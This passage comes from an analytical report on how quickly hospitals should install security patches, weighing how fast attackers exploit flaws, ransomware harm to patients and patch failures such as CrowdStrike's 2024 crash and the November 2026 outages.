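Much of the disagreement arises because the counts stop at different dates. Heaton's count stops when CISA lists the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. SecurityWeek reported that attackers have used a serious flaw in Oracle's web server software since January 2026, the month Oracle patched it, but that CISA did not add it to the catalogue until 24 August. Heaton's method would give that flaw a gap of about seven months. The catalogue also began only in 2021, so the method gives a 2017 flaw listed at the start a gap of four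 years, however early the attacks began.

Heaton's median is therefore a poor guide to attackers' speed, but Heaton is right that old flaws stay dangerous. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows that in the first week of September 2026 attackers were still trying flaws published in 2017 and 2018 on decoy machines. A hospital can't assume that attackers have lost interest in the flaws in a ten-year-old scanner.

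Intruders are also spreading faster once they are inside a network. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to start spreading from the first machine they entered, 65% faster than in 2024 (Stevenson, 2026, *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*). Even at a hospital that patches promptly, an engineer who takes an hour to approve isolating a machine may be too late.

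### Few flaws are ever used

All these measurements cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they show how fast attackers move but not how likely they are to exploit a given flaw.

That likelihood is low. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck said in November that 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, The Straits Times reported. That is about 1.4%. Combining this share with CrowdSec's timings gives a rough estimate of the risk of testing a patch for a week before installing it. Of every 1,000 new flaws, attackers would exploit about 14, about nine of them within a week of publication. For the other 991, a hospital that tested for a week would still patch before the first known attack, if one ever came.

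The 1.4% could be too low or too high. It may be too low because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and because attackers had only a few weeks to exploit flaws disclosed in October. It may be too high because VulnCheck counted about 130 flaws a month under active attack, while Google's count, mentioned earlier, averaged 18. VulnCheck gathers reports from many outside sources, which probably explains much of the difference.

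The total number of flaws is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 published flaws and 674 new listings in catalogues of exploited flaws over eight months of 2026, but avoids dividing one by the other. More organisations can now issue the official identifiers, so the number of published flaws has grown partly for administrative reasons. A 2026 listing may also concern a flaw from years before.

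Still, operators have more patches to handle each month. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in The Straits Times, though Selden counted 1,093 for the same month. Oracle's November update covered another 652. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes part of the change to AI, which it finds is measurably altering the pace at which flaws are both discovered and exploited.

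Operators cannot tell in advance which nine of every 1,000 flaws attackers will use within a week, though the questions in CISA's Directive 26-04 help them make a better guess.

### How long the repairs take

Organisations are getting slower at fixing the flaws that attackers use. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fix them had risen to 43 days, CyberScoop reported. The credit rating company Moody's found a longer median of 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

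"Fully fixed" is a demanding standard, since an organisation that patched 499 of its 500 affected computers on the first day would still not meet it. Even so, most organisations leave some machines unpatched throughout the weeks when attacks usually start. A week of testing accounts for a small part of a 43-day delay, which matches what Dissanayake and colleagues found in their study of where patches were delayed.

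Operators also start late. In Agarwal's two cases, the official warnings came seven and 11 weeks after the first fixes appeared in public, and until then hospitals and power companies had no notice that the fixes mattered.

An earlier case suggests that attackers exploit the gap between a fix and its public warning. In February 2025, Ivanti, which makes remote-access equipment, shipped a fix in what looked like a routine release. Mandiant judged that a group linked to China had probably studied the release, and by mid-March the group was breaking into unpatched equipment, weeks before Ivanti's warning. This is better evidence than the Sentry case that attackers learn from patches. Agarwal suggests that when a fix must be released before the full warning, the maintainers should publish an interim warning that names the affected versions. A hospital could not install anything based on such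 a warning, but it could block network access to the flaw.

### Java4Shell, from June to December 2026

Java4Shell is a flaw in how the Java runtime, which runs Java programs, decodes Base64, a way of writing data as plain text that websites use for login tokens, among other things. On some recent Intel and AMD chips, Java decodes Base64 with special fast instructions. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that if the input is 64 letter As followed by an equals sign, the fast code writes 64 bytes into a space that may hold only 50, overwriting the adjacent memory. Java rejects the input only after this has happened. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who has first arranged the adjacent memory carefully can take control of the server, in some products without a password.

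A Java user publicly reported unexplained crashes on 9 June, and a developer traced them to their cause on 8 September, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). Neither event led to a security warning. Calif, which had found one of October's PHP flaws, reported the Java flaw to Oracle on 24 October. Its researcher Quang Luong found it in an hour with an AI coding tool and built a working attack in two more, for less than $200 in computing costs, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*.

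Oracle released its patch at 21:00 UTC on 17 November, 161 days after the first crash report. Calif published the details the same day, including the input that causes a crash, but held back the attacks that take control of particular products. CISA issued an alert that evening calling for immediate patching, starting with internet-facing systems.

*Java Vulnerability Eyed Across Industry* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA advised operators who could not patch at once to check Base64 input before it reaches the program, limit its size and restrict access for people who have not logged in. But a hospital can't simply block Base64, because login systems need it. A size limit alone may not stop the attack either, because the input that causes the crash is only 65 characters long, shorter than many genuine login tokens.

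Finding the affected programs was even harder, because many products come with their own copy of Java, and CISA warned that these copies may not appear separately in an inventory. A hospital that updated Java on all its servers could still have a vulnerable copy inside a records program or appliance, and would have to wait for the supplier to update it. The standard editions of Java 8 and Java 11 do not have the flaw, so a hospital with older software may have been better off. Servers with ARM chips are also unaffected.

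Scans for vulnerable machines had begun by the early hours of 18 November, UTC, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers told to patch critical Java flaw immediately* (2026). CrowdSec released a detection rule at 11:34 UTC that day, about 14 hours after the patch. Inquisitr reported that, according to John Riggi of the American Hospital Association, US hospitals were searching their internal networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw. The association knew of no effect on hospitals beyond this work. Nobody had yet said publicly whether the flaw affected Oracle's Cerner patient records system, which many hospitals use, or how many hospitals had finished patching.

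No evidence links the flaw to the outages at banks and other companies in the week it became public, according to Silverman in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations*. Some people had suspected a connection because of the timing.

**19 to 24 November.** Three security companies had reported probing and attempted attacks by 19 November, but none had confirmed a successful one (Kovacs, 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*). Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers were still working on fixes for their own products. CrowdSec dates the first attempt to 24 November, when a scanner that called itself "java4shell-mass-scan" probed four machines. But a timeline on the same page, from CrowdSec's live tracker, puts the first exploitation on 18 November, before the company refined its rule. The time to exploit for this flaw is therefore one day,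 two days or a week, depending on the observer and the rule, and the averages for whole years are built from dates like these.

CrowdSec's refined rule was running on about 16,000 systems by 29 November. In five days it picked up one matching request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe. CISA had not added the flaw to the KEV catalogue by 27 November. When CrowdSec published its report on 30 November, it had seen no mass exploitation.

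On this evidence, a hospital that spent the first ten days testing Oracle's patch would probably have come to no harm. No one could have known this on 17 November, when one researcher with an AI tool had built a working attack from scratch in three hours. Attackers would have had to adapt the attack to each product, and Calif had kept its own versions private, which may explain why those ten days were calm. If Calif had published them, or if one attack had worked on every product, a ten-day delay could have been disastrous.

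### What an attack does to patients

Ransomware is malware that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. The best estimate of deaths from these attacks comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. They linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17% to 25%.

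The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients at hospitals that had not been attacked. A simple count of deaths would be misleading because a hospital under attack sends ambulances elsewhere, which changes its mix of patients. About three in 100 Medicare patients already in hospital would normally die there, but during an attack about four in 100 did. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

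That total is probably too low for the country as a whole. It leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulance had to drive further, and anyone who died at a neighbouring hospital that was suddenly overcrowded. It is also based on a small number of extra deaths, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. Attacked hospitals may also differ from others, although comparing each hospital with its own earlier record removes much of that problem.

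In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a San Diego health system for about a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examines two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked, comparing the four weeks before the attack with four weeks during it and four weeks after.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during |
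|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6,114 | 7,039 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Stroke cases more than doubled because ambulances brought in patients who would otherwise have gone to the hospitals under attack. Stroke treatment depends on speed, so longer waits are dangerous, but the study did not measure deaths or disability. It also had no comparison city. Visits stayed about 10% above their pre-attack level in the four weeks after the attack, so some of the rise probably had another cause, such as patients returning as the pandemic eased.

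In a follow-up on cardiac arrests at the neighbouring hospitals, Pham and colleagues (2024) reported a more alarming but less certain result. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. Those percentages come from a few dozen patients at most, so chance could explain part of the fall.

The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 affected far more hospitals at once. The ransomware, which spread by itself from one Windows computer to the next, disrupted about a third of the 236 hospital trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). The auditors identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, and the health service estimated the total at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care.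 The malware also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment.

Fewer than 40 of the trusts had infected computers. The rest were disrupted without being infected, in some cases because staff had hurriedly shut down email and other systems as a precaution.

Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March, 59 days before the attack, and the health service's IT body had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install it. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. Microsoft made a patch for the older Windows XP generally available only after the attack had begun.

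WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released. A trust that kept to the Australian health agency's standard timetable, which allowed a week for testing and four weeks in all, would have been protected a month before the attack. People who want to patch at once often cite WannaCry, but it is a weak argument for skipping testing, even though it is a strong argument for making sure patches are eventually installed.

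WannaCry also shows that an attack can seriously disrupt hospitals without a measurable rise in deaths. Ghafur and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the week of the attack, with no significant change in mortality. The attack was short because a researcher found a way within hours to stop it spreading. The American attacks that McGlave and colleagues studied often lasted much longer.

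### How many attacks a patch could have stopped

Neither McGlave and colleagues nor Dameff and colleagues sort attacks by how the intruders got in, so their figures do not show how much harm faster patching would prevent. Surveys give a rough idea. *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2024*, by the security company Sophos, surveyed 402 health organisations. Victims blamed exploited flaws for 34% of attacks and stolen passwords for another 34%. In the next year's survey, exploited flaws were the cause victims named most often, at 33%. Some victims may have guessed.

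Investigators' records for all industries show the same pattern. Mandiant found that attackers exploited flaws in 33% of the 2024 cases where it could identify how they got in, and used stolen passwords in 16%. It reported that exploits remained the most common entry method in 2025, while phone calls that trick staff into giving access rose to second. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 22% in 2022, according to SecurityWeek.

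If about a third of attacks on hospitals begin with a software flaw, perfect patching could prevent at most about a third of them. It could therefore have prevented at most about 14 to 22 of the 42 to 67 deaths estimated by McGlave and colleagues. This assumes that attacks that exploit flaws are as deadly as other attacks, which nobody has shown.

Even that third includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before any patching schedule could help. In 2025, at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more did so afterwards, Help Net Security reported. Quick patching could have stopped only the three later groups. In September 2020, ransomware forced University Hospital Düsseldorf to turn ambulances away. The hospital said it had installed the relevant patch the day it came out, in January. The intruders had apparently got in through the flaw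 before the hospital patched it and left themselves another way back in. One diverted patient died, although prosecutors later concluded they could not prove the delay was to blame.

One of the most disruptive attacks on American health care began with a stolen password, not an unpatched flaw. In February 2024, criminals used the password to enter Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments and prescriptions for much of the country. The chief executive of its parent company told Congress that the remote-access page did not ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals said the attack had directly affected patient care. A hospital with a limited budget might protect more patients by requiring that second proof everywhere than by cutting its patching time from two weeks to three days.

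### Whether destructive attacks are rising

In late 2026, experts disagreed about whether destructive attacks were becoming more common. Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations article that such attacks had recently fallen by some measures, relying on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Lindsay does not give CSET's numbers or say which measures fell. Attacks could have fallen because defenders are using AI to fix flaws before criminals reach them, but a fall over a few months could also be chance or a pause between campaigns.

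Other counts rose. Ransomware attacks on government bodies increased by 91% in a year, according to research by the company Comparitech cited in *‘No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune’* (Kobie, 2026). *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reports a 77% increase in "previously undisclosed" ransomware claims and describes data theft as the main threat. Data theft harms patients' privacy but doesn't necessarily stop a hospital from treating them, so thefts could rise while destructive attacks fall.

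Criminals' own claims are also unreliable. Stevenson reports that the attackers behind a 2026 breach of Canvas, an education platform, said they had taken the records of 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400. The non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. CISA had added 246 flaws to the KEV catalogue by 30 September, one more than in the whole of 2025. A single flaw can lead to one break-in or 10,000, so the number of breaches can fall while the number of exploited flaws rises. Specialists told Stevenson that ransomware and the use of software flaws had both increased, but that records were too incomplete to calculate the rise across all kinds of attack.

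None of these counts is specific to hospitals. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) attributes hospitals' risk to weak regulation, lack of money and mergers, none of which depends on the trend in attacks. For anyone deciding how long to test a particular patch, the overall trend matters less than the flaw it fixes. Most flaws would go unused even if attacks doubled, while a flaw that criminals are already exploiting on machines like the hospital's own is urgent even in a year with few attacks.

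## How often patches fail, and what a failed patch does

Rushing out a patch for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting makes sense only if the patch is unlikely to do comparable damage. That depends on how often patches fail, how many machines a bad one reaches and how long staff take to undo it. Researchers have measured failure rates, though mostly some years ago. The evidence on spread and recovery comes from a handful of large failures, and most of the famous ones were not caused by security patches.

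### Measured failure rates

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled repairs that developers had made after release to four operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and an unnamed commercial system. Depending on the system, between 14.8% and 24.4% of the repairs were wrong in a way that affected users. Of the wrong repairs, 43% led to crashes, freezes, corrupted data or security problems. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the wrong repairs, which is a concern for emergencies, when whoever is available may have to write the fix.

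Most of those repairs had nothing to do with security. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected more than 4,000 fixes for security flaws in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that 7% of the fixes did not fully close the flaw and that nearly 5% damaged the software. These rates are lower than Yin's, perhaps because security fixes tend to change less code, though the two teams also counted differently.

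Both studies miss faults that nobody noticed, so the true rates may be higher. But Li and Paxson looked at changes in the projects' code, and developers may have corrected some of the bad ones before release.

Operators report similar numbers. Crameri, Knezevic and colleagues (2007), in *Staged Deployment in Mirage*, asked 50 system administrators how often software upgrades of all kinds caused problems, and the average answer was 8.6%. In Google's 2024 DORA survey of software teams, the best-performing group said 5% of its releases needed urgent repair or reversal, and the worst-performing group said 40%. These figures are respondents' estimates of their own work, and few of the changes were security patches.

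The failure rate per fix differs from the failure rate per installation. If each fix has a 5% chance of breaking something and a monthly update contains 20 fixes, the chance that the update contains at least one bad fix is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Microsoft's updates contain far more than 20 fixes, yet most computers install them without trouble, probably because most bad fixes cause problems only on certain machines, such as those with a particular printer or an old medical program. A hospital with unusual equipment should therefore expect more trouble than the average office.

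By Li and Paxson's rate, nearly 50 of every 1,000 security patches damage the software. By the earlier estimate, attackers exploit about nine of every 1,000 new flaws within a week of publication. Neither number is the risk to a particular hospital, since attackers may never reach it and a bad patch may not affect its machines. A break-in is also usually worse than a broken patch. Still, for an ordinary flaw with no sign of an attack, the patch is more likely than the flaw to cause trouble somewhere in its first week. Once attackers are known to be using the flaw, the flaw is more likely to cause trouble.

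The best-known figure for medical devices comes from the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the fault in a change made after the device first went on sale. Device software evidently tends to go wrong when it is changed, but the FDA did not count the changes that led to no recall, so its figure doesn't give the chance that any one update will fail.

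### What has changed since those studies

Large software projects now run automated tests on nearly every change, and many vendors release updates to a small share of customers first. Both practices should have lowered the failure rate, but vendors also have many more flaws to fix and less time for each. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said in a Reuters article, republished by The Straits Times, that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle".

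Hurried patches were going wrong before AI was used to find flaws. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of most modern processors. Within a week, Microsoft had suspended its patch for some computers with AMD chips because it stopped them from starting. Two weeks later, Intel told customers to stop installing its fix, which was making machines restart unexpectedly.

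Three cases from 2025 show the main ways a patch can fail:

- **The flaw stays open.** Microsoft patched SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 8 July. Attackers got around the patch, and Microsoft had to issue stronger ones less than two weeks later.
- **The fix needs a second fix, which causes a fault of its own.** On 14 October, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows Server Update Services, which organisations use to distribute Microsoft's patches to their own computers. The patch was incomplete, so Microsoft issued another on 23 October. The replacement stopped a small number of servers from receiving later patches without a restart.
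- **The patch breaks something else.** The same October update for Windows 11 disabled USB keyboards and mice in the recovery screen, the tool people use to repair a computer that will not start. Microsoft corrected it six days later.

These cases became news because they were serious, so they are poor evidence of how common such failures are. In 2022, staff at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, said that roughly 10% to 20% of the flaws it handled resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. This is a share of flaws, not the share of patches that fail, and it is probably higher because researchers often look for new flaws in recently patched code.

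### The CrowdStrike failure, step by step

In July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers running Falcon, a product that watches for signs of attack. Falcon has a main program, called the sensor, and data files that define what the sensor looks for. The faulty update was one of these data files. It fixed no software flaw, so it was not a patch, but it is relevant here because it reached computers automatically, as many patches do, and changed how a program deep inside Windows behaved.

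CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the failure developed over five months:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks misusing the channels through which Windows programs pass messages to each other. The definition of this feature listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it information supplied only 20 values.
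2. In March and April, CrowdStrike tested the feature and sent out four sets of detection rules for it. Each had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never needed the missing value, and nothing went wrong.
3. In July, CrowdStrike wrote two more sets of rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, compared the rules with the definition. The definition called for 21 fields, so the rules passed.
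4. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent the rules to customers. Sensors that received them tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of the list and read memory they should not have touched. The sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error of this kind stops the whole computer.

The checker had confirmed that the rules matched the definition, which did not match the product. Testing the file on one Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had relied on the checker, the tests in March and the four earlier releases that had caused no trouble.

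The file reached everyone at once because CrowdStrike did not stage this kind of release. Customers could choose to run an older version of the sensor, and many did, but that setting did not apply to the data files. A hospital that had stayed one version behind still got the new file within minutes. CrowdStrike has since begun staging these releases and given customers some control over when they arrive.

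CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, or more than 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file did little for most of them, because they crashed each time they started, usually before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each computer in a repair mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

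### What the crash did to hospitals

Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled all non-urgent appointments and operations that day. The widest measurement comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, by Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in the medical journal JAMA Network Open. The researchers regularly probed the parts of US hospital networks that are visible from the internet and looked for services that stopped answering when the faulty file went out and answered again later.

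The researchers had usable data for 2,232 hospitals, more than a third of all US hospitals. Of these, 759 (34%) had at least one such disruption. The researchers counted 1,098 affected services. About 22% were directly related to patients, including access to health records, viewing of scans and fetal monitoring. Another 15% supported hospital operations, and 5% were for research. The researchers could not tell what the rest were for. About 58% of all the affected services were back within six hours, while about 8% took more than two days.

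In a statement to WIRED, CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed with the hospitals that they used its software, and noted that a Microsoft cloud service had failed at about the same time. These objections are reasonable, and some of the 759 hospitals may have had unrelated problems. But the method could also miss many disruptions. A probe from outside cannot detect a crashed computer on a ward, and a hospital whose website stayed up would count as undisrupted even if its nurses were writing on paper. The study also didn't measure harm to patients, so it provides no estimate of deaths to compare with the 42 to 67 that McGlave and colleagues attributed to ransomware.

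### The same failure in 2010

Fourteen years earlier, another security company had made much the same mistake. On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent out a routine file describing new viruses. The file wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP with its third service pack, McAfee's program removed or isolated svchost.exe. The computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

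The Associated Press reported at the time that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed planned operations and stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries. McAfee withdrew the file within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to carry a copy of the missing file to each machine.

In a document that ZDNet published, McAfee said that none of its test machines had run that version of Windows with the current version of its antivirus program, though both were in wide use. Like CrowdStrike's rules, McAfee's file was detection data, not a patch, and did not go to a small group of customers first.

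### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures between 12 and 17 November 2026 revived the argument about hurried patching. Detailed explanations have since appeared for two of them, at Microsoft and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control.

The Microsoft 365 outage came from a July update to the company's gateway servers, which pass users' traffic on to services such as Outlook (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). Under heavy load, a fault in the update left tasks on a server queuing for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft usually tests on its older, weaker machines because it expects those to fail first, but this fault was worse on newer ones.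 The company also tries changes on a small part of its network before installing them everywhere. That did not reveal the fault either, and the update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that combined on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The preliminary report had attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated problem. As each server failed, automated systems sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were not responding. Rolling back recent updates did not help because the faulty one was not recent, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old code. Users had trouble for almost 24 hours, according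 to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Even a month of testing would not have caught this fault. But the case is weak evidence about security patches. Microsoft says the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online, its email service, and is absent from standard Windows. No customer could have caused or avoided it by patching differently.

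The FAA's failure came from a new router. On 13 November, unreliable radar and radio signals at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights led the agency to stop departures nationwide. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). When they returned on 13 November, the router still would not configure properly because of a flaw in the fibre-optic line. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said, and messages flooded the network.

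The companies involved give different accounts. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's manufacturer maintains that the device worked as the installer had configured it. None of these accounts involves a security patch, but the sequence is still instructive for anyone who installs patches. The failed attempt in October was a warning, and requiring someone to explain it before a second attempt might have kept the flights running.

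The network stabilized once L3Harris disconnected El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas. Flights resumed at 8:15 pm, nearly five hours after the trouble began. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but said the stop did not directly cause all of them. It then switched off the responsible router function on more than 60 other devices. A permanent fix depends on new software from the manufacturer.

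### Who blames patching, and on what evidence

Officials have been more definite in ruling out a cyberattack than in explaining what caused the outages. "This is not a cyberattack," said Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026). In an interview on 17 November, he connected the disruptions to companies patching flaws "on much larger scale", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. The next day, he told lawmakers that they were separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). This broader category covers the FAA's router as well as patches. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the causes differed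 in each case, but told reporters that patching was sometimes disruptive.

The direct claim that security patches caused the outages comes from three anonymous people familiar with private talks. They told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, repeats this but notes that her publication had not verified it. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relies on the same newspaper report, so despite the headline it is not a second source. It does quote more fully a congressional official, who told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". If the account is right, the people who briefed Congress were in a position to know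 the cause, but they may also have preferred an explanation that made an outage look like a result of diligence.

Outside experts mostly find the explanation plausible, but they have not seen the records. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that "when patching at scale, some can cause problems", according to the Reuters article in The Straits Times. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks hurried updates may have contributed, but says the public evidence suggests unconnected events with different technical causes. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

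JPMorgan Chase's spokesman blamed a software bug and said the problem was Chase's alone, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). Customers of other banks noticed delays only when they dealt with Chase. Chase's transactions were back to normal by that evening, according to *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* (Free Press Journal).

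| Organisation and date | Stated cause | Evidence that a security patch was involved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | A fault in a July update to its own gateway servers | None reported | Company reports: Microsoft, Constantin |
| FAA, 13 November | A new router, forced onto a flawed fibre line | None; the work replaced old equipment | Testimony to Congress: MPR News |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A "software bug in an on-premise hardware system" | Anonymous accounts of what bank executives told Congress | Company statement: Bussewitz and Sweet; anonymous: Stanciuc |
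| United Airlines, 16 November | A technical problem, not described further | None reported | Press report: Deutscher |
| Apple, 17 November | An "internal update" | Possible, but Apple's statement does not give the update's purpose | Company statement: ABC News |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | None given | Anonymous accounts of what the agency told Congress | Press report: Deutscher; anonymous: Stanciuc |

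A security patch seems least likely to have caused the two outages with the fullest explanations. Patching remains a reasonable suspicion at Chase and the NSA, and a possibility at Apple. However, a rush to install Oracle's Java patch cannot explain the failures at Microsoft, the FAA and Chase, which all began before Oracle released it. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some patches for flaws found by AI were causing system failures.

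AI may not have played a direct part in the FAA's failure either. The agency had expanded an AI tool for managing air traffic a few days earlier, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that the tool was connected to the main radar and tracking systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of both parties have introduced a bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers have also proposed safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies. The US had a Cyber Safety Review Board from 2022, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, before the board had examined the CrowdStrike crash.

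A board could help most with cases like Chase's, where the public has one sentence from a spokesman and some anonymous briefings. Air accident investigators publish the sequence of events so that other airlines can avoid repeating it. A bank or hospital trying to learn from Chase's failure has nothing comparable to read. Congress would have to give the board the power to demand records, since few companies will volunteer an account of their own mistakes.

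Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want a national effort to strengthen defences against attacks that use AI. In a letter to Clayton, they warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems "can take weeks or months, potentially disrupting essential services" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Their main concern is that patches arrive too slowly, the opposite of the worry the outages prompted.

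The administration responded to the grounded flights by asking for money. Duffy nearly doubled a request for the FAA to $50 billion, MPR News reported, although several lawmakers doubt that Congress will approve all of it. New equipment would replace the old systems that the flood of messages overwhelmed. But the failure happened while technicians were installing new equipment, so replacing equipment faster would also mean more installations that could go wrong.

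### How far a failure spreads and how long it lasts

Failure rates are a poor measure of damage, because most bad changes do little harm and a few do a great deal. L3Harris says that it and the FAA had already moved thousands of sites from copper to fibre, largely without interrupting service. The programme's failure rate was low, but one installation grounded the country's flights. CrowdStrike had also sent out four sets of rules for the same feature without incident before the faulty one. A supplier's good record is therefore weak evidence that its next update is safe to install everywhere at once.

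How many machines a bad update reaches depends largely on how the supplier distributes it. CrowdStrike's file hit millions of computers because every customer received it on the same schedule. Hospitals normally cope with a failure by sending patients elsewhere, as those in San Diego did during the 2021 ransomware attack, but they can't rely on that when the same update disables neighbouring hospitals that morning. In this respect a bad update can be worse than most attacks, which usually hit one hospital or group at a time.

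Bad updates tend to do less lasting damage than attacks. The San Diego attack caused disruption for about a month, while most of the services in Tully's study were back within six hours. After a failed update, staff usually know which file to remove, and there is no intruder to find and no stolen data. Recovery is slow when the failure also disables the means of repair. The computers that McAfee and CrowdStrike disabled could not download a correction, and Microsoft's servers failed again under the waiting traffic as soon as they restarted.

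When a failed update has to be repaired by hand, a hospital's recovery time depends partly on how many technicians are available. Suppose an update stops 3,000 computers, each needs 15 minutes of hands-on work, and 20 technicians are available. The repairs take 37.5 hours, not counting time to walk between wards or look up encryption keys. If the fault were noticed when the update had reached only 100 computers, the same team would finish in 1.25 hours.

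## Whether tests can show that a machine-written patch is correct

A bad patch is best caught before anyone installs it. AI systems can now write patches in minutes, much faster than people can read them, so automated tests do most of the checking. A hospital that installs such a patch therefore depends on what those tests can detect.

### How an AI system writes a patch

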